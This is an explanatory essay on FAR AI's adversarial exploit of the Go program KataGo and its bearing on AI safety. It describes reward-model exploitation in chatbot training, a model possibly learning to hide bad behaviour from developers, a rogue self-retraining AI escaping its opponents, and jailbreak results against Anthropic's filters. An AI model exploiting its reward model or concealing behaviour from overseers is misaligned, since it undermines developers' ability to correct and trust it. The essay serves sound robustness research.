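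KataGo has since adopted transformers too. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new networks make fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but it gives no results for rings. The earlier vision transformer was defeated, so the new networks may still misread rings.

### The broad claim

KataGo's failure with rings does not mean that it has no concepts. In the comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu described a small network that he had trained only to predict human moves. He did not give it the winners or scores of the games, but it developed an internal feature that a Go player would recognise as territory.

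KataGo's strength also seems to depend heavily on judgement. In *Go Lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse about KataGo's 2026 match against Shin Jin-seo. Morse thought Shin was better at working out sequences of moves in all three games, while KataGo was far better at judging which of the resulting positions was best. This is one teacher's opinion of three games, but we would expect the opposite from a program that calculates well and understands nothing.

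In 2026, AI systems built on neural networks solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. A system cannot copy the proof of an open problem from its training data, so these results are strong evidence against the idea that deep learning systems cannot generalize to new situations. But they are little evidence about KataGo, which is much smaller and was trained differently.

This evidence does not undermine Marcus's more cautious conclusion that we can never be sure such systems will cope with something new. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo for more than three years before the adversary began to beat it with rings. A few people had noticed the weakness by then, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited it.

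## Does a result in Go bear on language models and AI safety?

Although a Go program's defeat harms nobody, FAR AI's team used Go to test a wider assumption, that AI systems stop making absurd mistakes once they are capable enough. Researchers had known for nearly a decade that adding faint static to a picture can make a neural network mislabel it, and many expected such problems to disappear as systems improved. KataGo was far better than any human at ordinary Go but still had a weakness of this kind. Gleave and colleagues concluded that worst-case robustness, meaning how well a system performs in the situations it handles worst, was lagging behind average performance.

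They advised against using such systems where someone has a motive to attack them, and urged caution wherever a failure would be dangerous, because real conditions always differ somewhat from training. Their most disputed claim was about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their users intend.

### When one AI system scores another

Most alignment proposals use "helper" AI systems to train or supervise a main one, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the FAR AI research agenda that includes the Go work. A common example is the reward model, which developers use to train chatbots from human feedback:

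1. The main model writes several answers to a question, and people say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences.
3. The main model writes many more answers than people could read, and the reward model scores them.
4. Training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely.

The last step can go wrong even if the reward model is nearly always right. Suppose it scores answers out of 10, the best honest answers get a 9, and one answer in 10,000 deserves a 2 but gets a 10. In a random sample, these errors raise the average score by less than a thousandth of a point, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect them. But training favours the highest scores, so once the main model happens to produce such answers, it will learn to produce more of them.

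The main model is then in the position of the Go adversary, and the reward model is in KataGo's. The main model doesn't need hostile intent to exploit the reward model. The adversary had none, and found the cyclic attack because training rewarded whatever won.

### Was the flaw obvious?

Some readers thought the Go result was too predictable to matter. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR AI, recalled that many people told him at the start he was wasting his time. About half thought he was extremely unlikely to find a flaw that would let someone beat a superhuman Go program. The other half said such flaws obviously existed, so there was no point in demonstrating one. Both groups were usually very confident. The even split is only Gleave's impression, because he didn't run a survey, though he later wished he had.

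One commenter in the second camp had helped find a way to exploit AlphaZero at connect-four in 2018. The commenter argued that neural networks have no guaranteed worst-case performance, so the only news was that the flaws are not too hard to find.

Gleave had also thought a flaw likely, but he had not known how hard it would be to find. The adversary had to beat KataGo's search as well as its network, and a search with unlimited time would find the right move. Other research had found that image classifiers are harder to attack when trained on more data. After patching KataGo against the pass attack, the team considered cancelling the adversary's training, but let it run because they had idle processors. A few days later its win rate jumped. Gleave said the experiments had convinced him that robustness improves less with scale than he had thought.

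People may have been able to predict that a flaw existed, but not that it would be so simple. Another commenter had expected adversaries to beat Go programs but was surprised that a person could learn the method without colossal effort.

### A curiosity that developers will patch?

Another commenter called the result "a curiosity at best", because it exploited a weakness of one type of neural network and more training would almost certainly fix it. The connect-four commenter replied that Go programs might well show no further flaws after a patch, but only because few people have a reason to look for them. The same commenter asked whether the sceptic would offer odds of 1,000 to 1 that 50 researcher-years of searching would find nothing new.

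The same critic asked for predictions testable before AI becomes much more powerful, such as which systems would no longer have flaws like this. The critic suspected that many people in 2015 would have predicted that such attacks would work on image classifiers but not on a vastly superhuman Go program. The sceptic replied that the claim had been about this one weakness, not about whether all such weaknesses would disappear.

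The later experiments gave evidence against even the narrower claim. Retrained adversaries kept building rings that KataGo misjudged, and they also beat the vision transformer, a different type of network. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had also suspected that the weakness came from convolutional networks. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's 2024 summary of these experiments, he wrote "looks like I was wrong", though he noted that the attack on the transformer looked distinctly different.

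### Is KataGo too small to be robust?

Gwern's second explanation concerned the size of KataGo's network, which has roughly 100 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Some theoretical work suggests that a network needs far more parameters to fit its data smoothly than just to fit it. In a smooth fit, small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. In the simplest version, fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, where d is the number of dimensions in each example.

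A rough calculation for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gives about 100 billion parameters. If Go is about as hard as ImageNet, KataGo is a thousand times too small. Gwern presented this as speculation, and the theory may not apply to Go, where a single stone can change who wins.

If he is right, much larger systems might have far fewer flaws. He still considered the result bad news for safety because the exploit had been so hard to find and was so easy to use. He expected this to favour attackers in three ways:

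- **A trusted system stays still.** Attackers can study a fixed copy for as long as they like, and they may need to succeed only once.
- **Patches cover only known flaws.** Developers who find the "circle exploit" may still miss a square or a triangle.
- **A rogue system keeps changing.** If an AI regularly trains larger versions of itself, old exploits may stop working, and its opponents are unlikely to get a copy to practise on.

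Developers could switch between several different models so that no single exploit always works, but that costs more.

One commenter thought people could have found the cyclic attack unaided, estimating that 100 good players testing 1,000 ideas for exploits would find it within ten weeks. Gwern doubted this, since Go players had used open-source programs for years without finding it. He compared the adversary to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of strange inputs to software and often finds bugs that human reviewers have missed for decades. The attack's history partly supports both views, since people noticed the weakness first but an adversary made it a reliable way to win.

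Other commenters saw an advantage in fragile AI, because people might use a model's weaknesses to make it reveal something it was hiding, such as a break-in to a computer system. An author of the FAR AI agenda agreed that this could provide an early warning, but expected that very powerful systems would eventually make themselves robust, if robustness is achievable at all, so the useful period might be short.

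### Does a weak reward model only cost more feedback?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questioned the alignment argument itself. He accepted that a main model will exploit its reward model but thought the consequences were mild, because developers keep collecting human ratings during training. When the main model produces answers that the reward model overrates, people see some of them and mark them down. Developers then update the reward model, and the exploit no longer earns a high score.

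On this view, the reward model only has to be accurate on the answers the main model currently gives, not on every possible answer. Developers usually also penalise the main model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Weak robustness therefore means training needs more human feedback. Greenblatt thought larger models needed less of it, and companies had good commercial reasons to reduce it further.

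Gleave largely agreed about ordinary chatbot training. At worst, he wrote, the main model would move from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. But he thought training could require an enormous amount of extra feedback. If exploits vary in ten ways, with two options for each, a reward model that learns a general lesson from each correction might need about ten corrections, while one that has to see every combination needs 1,024. If exploits vary in twenty ways, the second model needs more than a million, and developers might as well have people rate the answers directly.

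KataGo's nine rounds of training against adversaries look more like the second case, since KataGo learned to beat each adversary but still lost to slightly different rings. That is a reason to take Gleave's worry seriously, but language models learn from a much wider range of material and may generalise better from corrections.

The two disagreed more sharply about tasks that people cannot judge, such as checking a computer program too complicated for anyone to follow. Researchers have proposed that AI systems help people evaluate such work, for example by debating each other in front of a human judge. Greenblatt thought his argument covered these methods too. Gleave replied that the corrections would stop, because people cannot mark down a bad answer if they cannot tell it is bad.

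Gleave also suggested a way around his own objection. These methods must already handle human judges who often say "I don't know". A helper might learn to give the same response to suspicious answers, which the system could then examine more carefully. He thought this would still be hard, but perhaps easier than building a helper that nobody can fool.

They also disagreed about how much harm a temporary exploit does. Greenblatt expected somewhat worse performance, which developers would notice early and want to fix. Gleave feared that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could strengthen some part of the model that works against its developers, and that later corrections might teach that part to hide. He proposed returning the main model to an earlier saved version each time people find an exploit, then retraining it with the corrected reward model. This would be slower but should avoid building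 on behaviour rewarded by mistake.

Greenblatt's argument is convincing where people can check a system's answers and keep checking them. The Go experiments cannot settle the harder case, where people can't check the answers, because the winner of a Go game is always clear. They do show that a system can be given many correct examples of a flaw and still not learn the general lesson, which is the part of Gleave's argument that most needed evidence.

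### Is Go a fair test?

KataGo and a typical language model differ in ways that matter to an attacker.

| | KataGo in these experiments | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Does the target change? | No, the adversary trained against frozen copies | A downloaded copy stays fixed, but a company can update a model it hosts |
| How many attempts? | As many as the attacker can afford to compute | The same for a downloaded copy; a company can monitor and block users of a hosted model |
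| Is success clear? | Yes, someone wins the game | Often a matter of judgement |
| Size of the network | About 0.1 billion parameters | Often tens or hundreds of billions |
| Possible inputs | At most 361 points on the board, or a pass | Almost any text, and often images |

The first four rows mostly suggest that KataGo was an easier target than a large model on a company's servers. With the same unlimited practice, an adversary might beat human experts too. One commenter imagined a strong amateur studying a program that travels back in time to play the same professional millions of times. The commenter thought the program might find a blind spot. Nobody can run this experiment, so the Go result does not prove that human experts lack such weaknesses.

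How much practice an attacker gets against a language model depends on how a company releases it. Anyone can practise on a model that is free to download. Hosted models are better protected, but Gwern doubted that a company would notice a systematic search for exploits among the vast amount of text its models process.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* makes the opposite case, that Go favours the defender:

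- Go programs are much further above human level than most AI systems are, so they have skill to spare.
- An attacker can make only legal moves, which leaves far fewer options than writing any text at all.
- Resisting attacks is part of playing well, so in principle a program need not give up ordinary strength to become robust.
- The defenders knew what they were defending against. People can explain the cyclic attack to a novice, who can then avoid it.

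The paper argues that if defence fails even in Go, it will probably be harder in the open-ended situations where people want to use AI. The third point is weaker in practice, because KataGo's nine rounds of training did make it worse at ordinary Go. A chatbot can also refuse a suspicious request or pass it to a person, while KataGo has to choose a move.

The paper's figures on computing also complicate the comparison. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, so blocking a known attack took relatively little. But a defender also has to block attacks it has not seen, and training the final adversary took only 26% as much computing as training the defended KataGo. The "atari" adversary took less than 5%.

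All the Go programs tested also learned by self-play, which may explain part of the weakness but is not how language models acquire most of their knowledge. The paper suggests that other methods might do better, such as training against a varied population of opponents, or approximating a strategy that no opponent can exploit, as DeepNash does for the board game Stratego.

Two computer scientists outside the project commented on the later experiments in *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a July 2024 article in Scientific American. Stephen Casper of MIT called them some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models reliably behave as desired. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign said they left a significant question about how to build AI agents that people can trust. But he was less sure what they meant for AI that surpasses humans in every area, and thought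 the main lesson was that "we do not fully understand the AI systems we build today".

Gleave went further in the same article, saying that if researchers could not solve the problem in Go, there seemed little prospect of soon fixing similar problems such as jailbreaks in ChatGPT. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to provide harmful information it was trained to withhold.

### Evidence from language models

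FAR AI later studied how scale affects robustness in language models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked models of many sizes, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Without specific safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. This matches the claim that greater capability alone does not make a model robust.

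The team then trained the models on examples of attacks. Larger models learned from fewer examples, although their training used more computing overall. In every model studied, attackers gained more from extra computing than defenders did. But the trends suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage as models trained this way get larger, a more hopeful result than any from the Go experiments.

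Tests of chatbots show that defences can help a great deal. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added separate networks that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues report that 86% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test succeeded without these filters, and 4.4% with them. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system. Four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many questions.

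The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a similar pattern in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for those of a model released six months later.

Gleave was therefore right, at least through 2025, that developers would not eliminate jailbreaks, but he was too pessimistic about how much harder they could make jailbreaking. Similarly, in Go, KataGo's defences made attacks harder but did not stop them.

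The failures themselves are less alike. KataGo lost because it misjudged who was winning, which it was trained to predict. A jailbroken chatbot may understand the request and answer accurately when it should have refused, so a jailbreak is weak evidence about whether the model has a hidden gap in its abilities.

Anthropic's filters are a closer parallel to the reward-model argument, because they are helper systems that judge another model's output. But the people attacking them had to work through a service that Anthropic controlled, while a main model in training gets a score for every answer it tries, often over a very large number of attempts. A filter that withstands thousands of hours of human effort might still fail against a model trained this way, and jailbreak tests do not measure whether it would.
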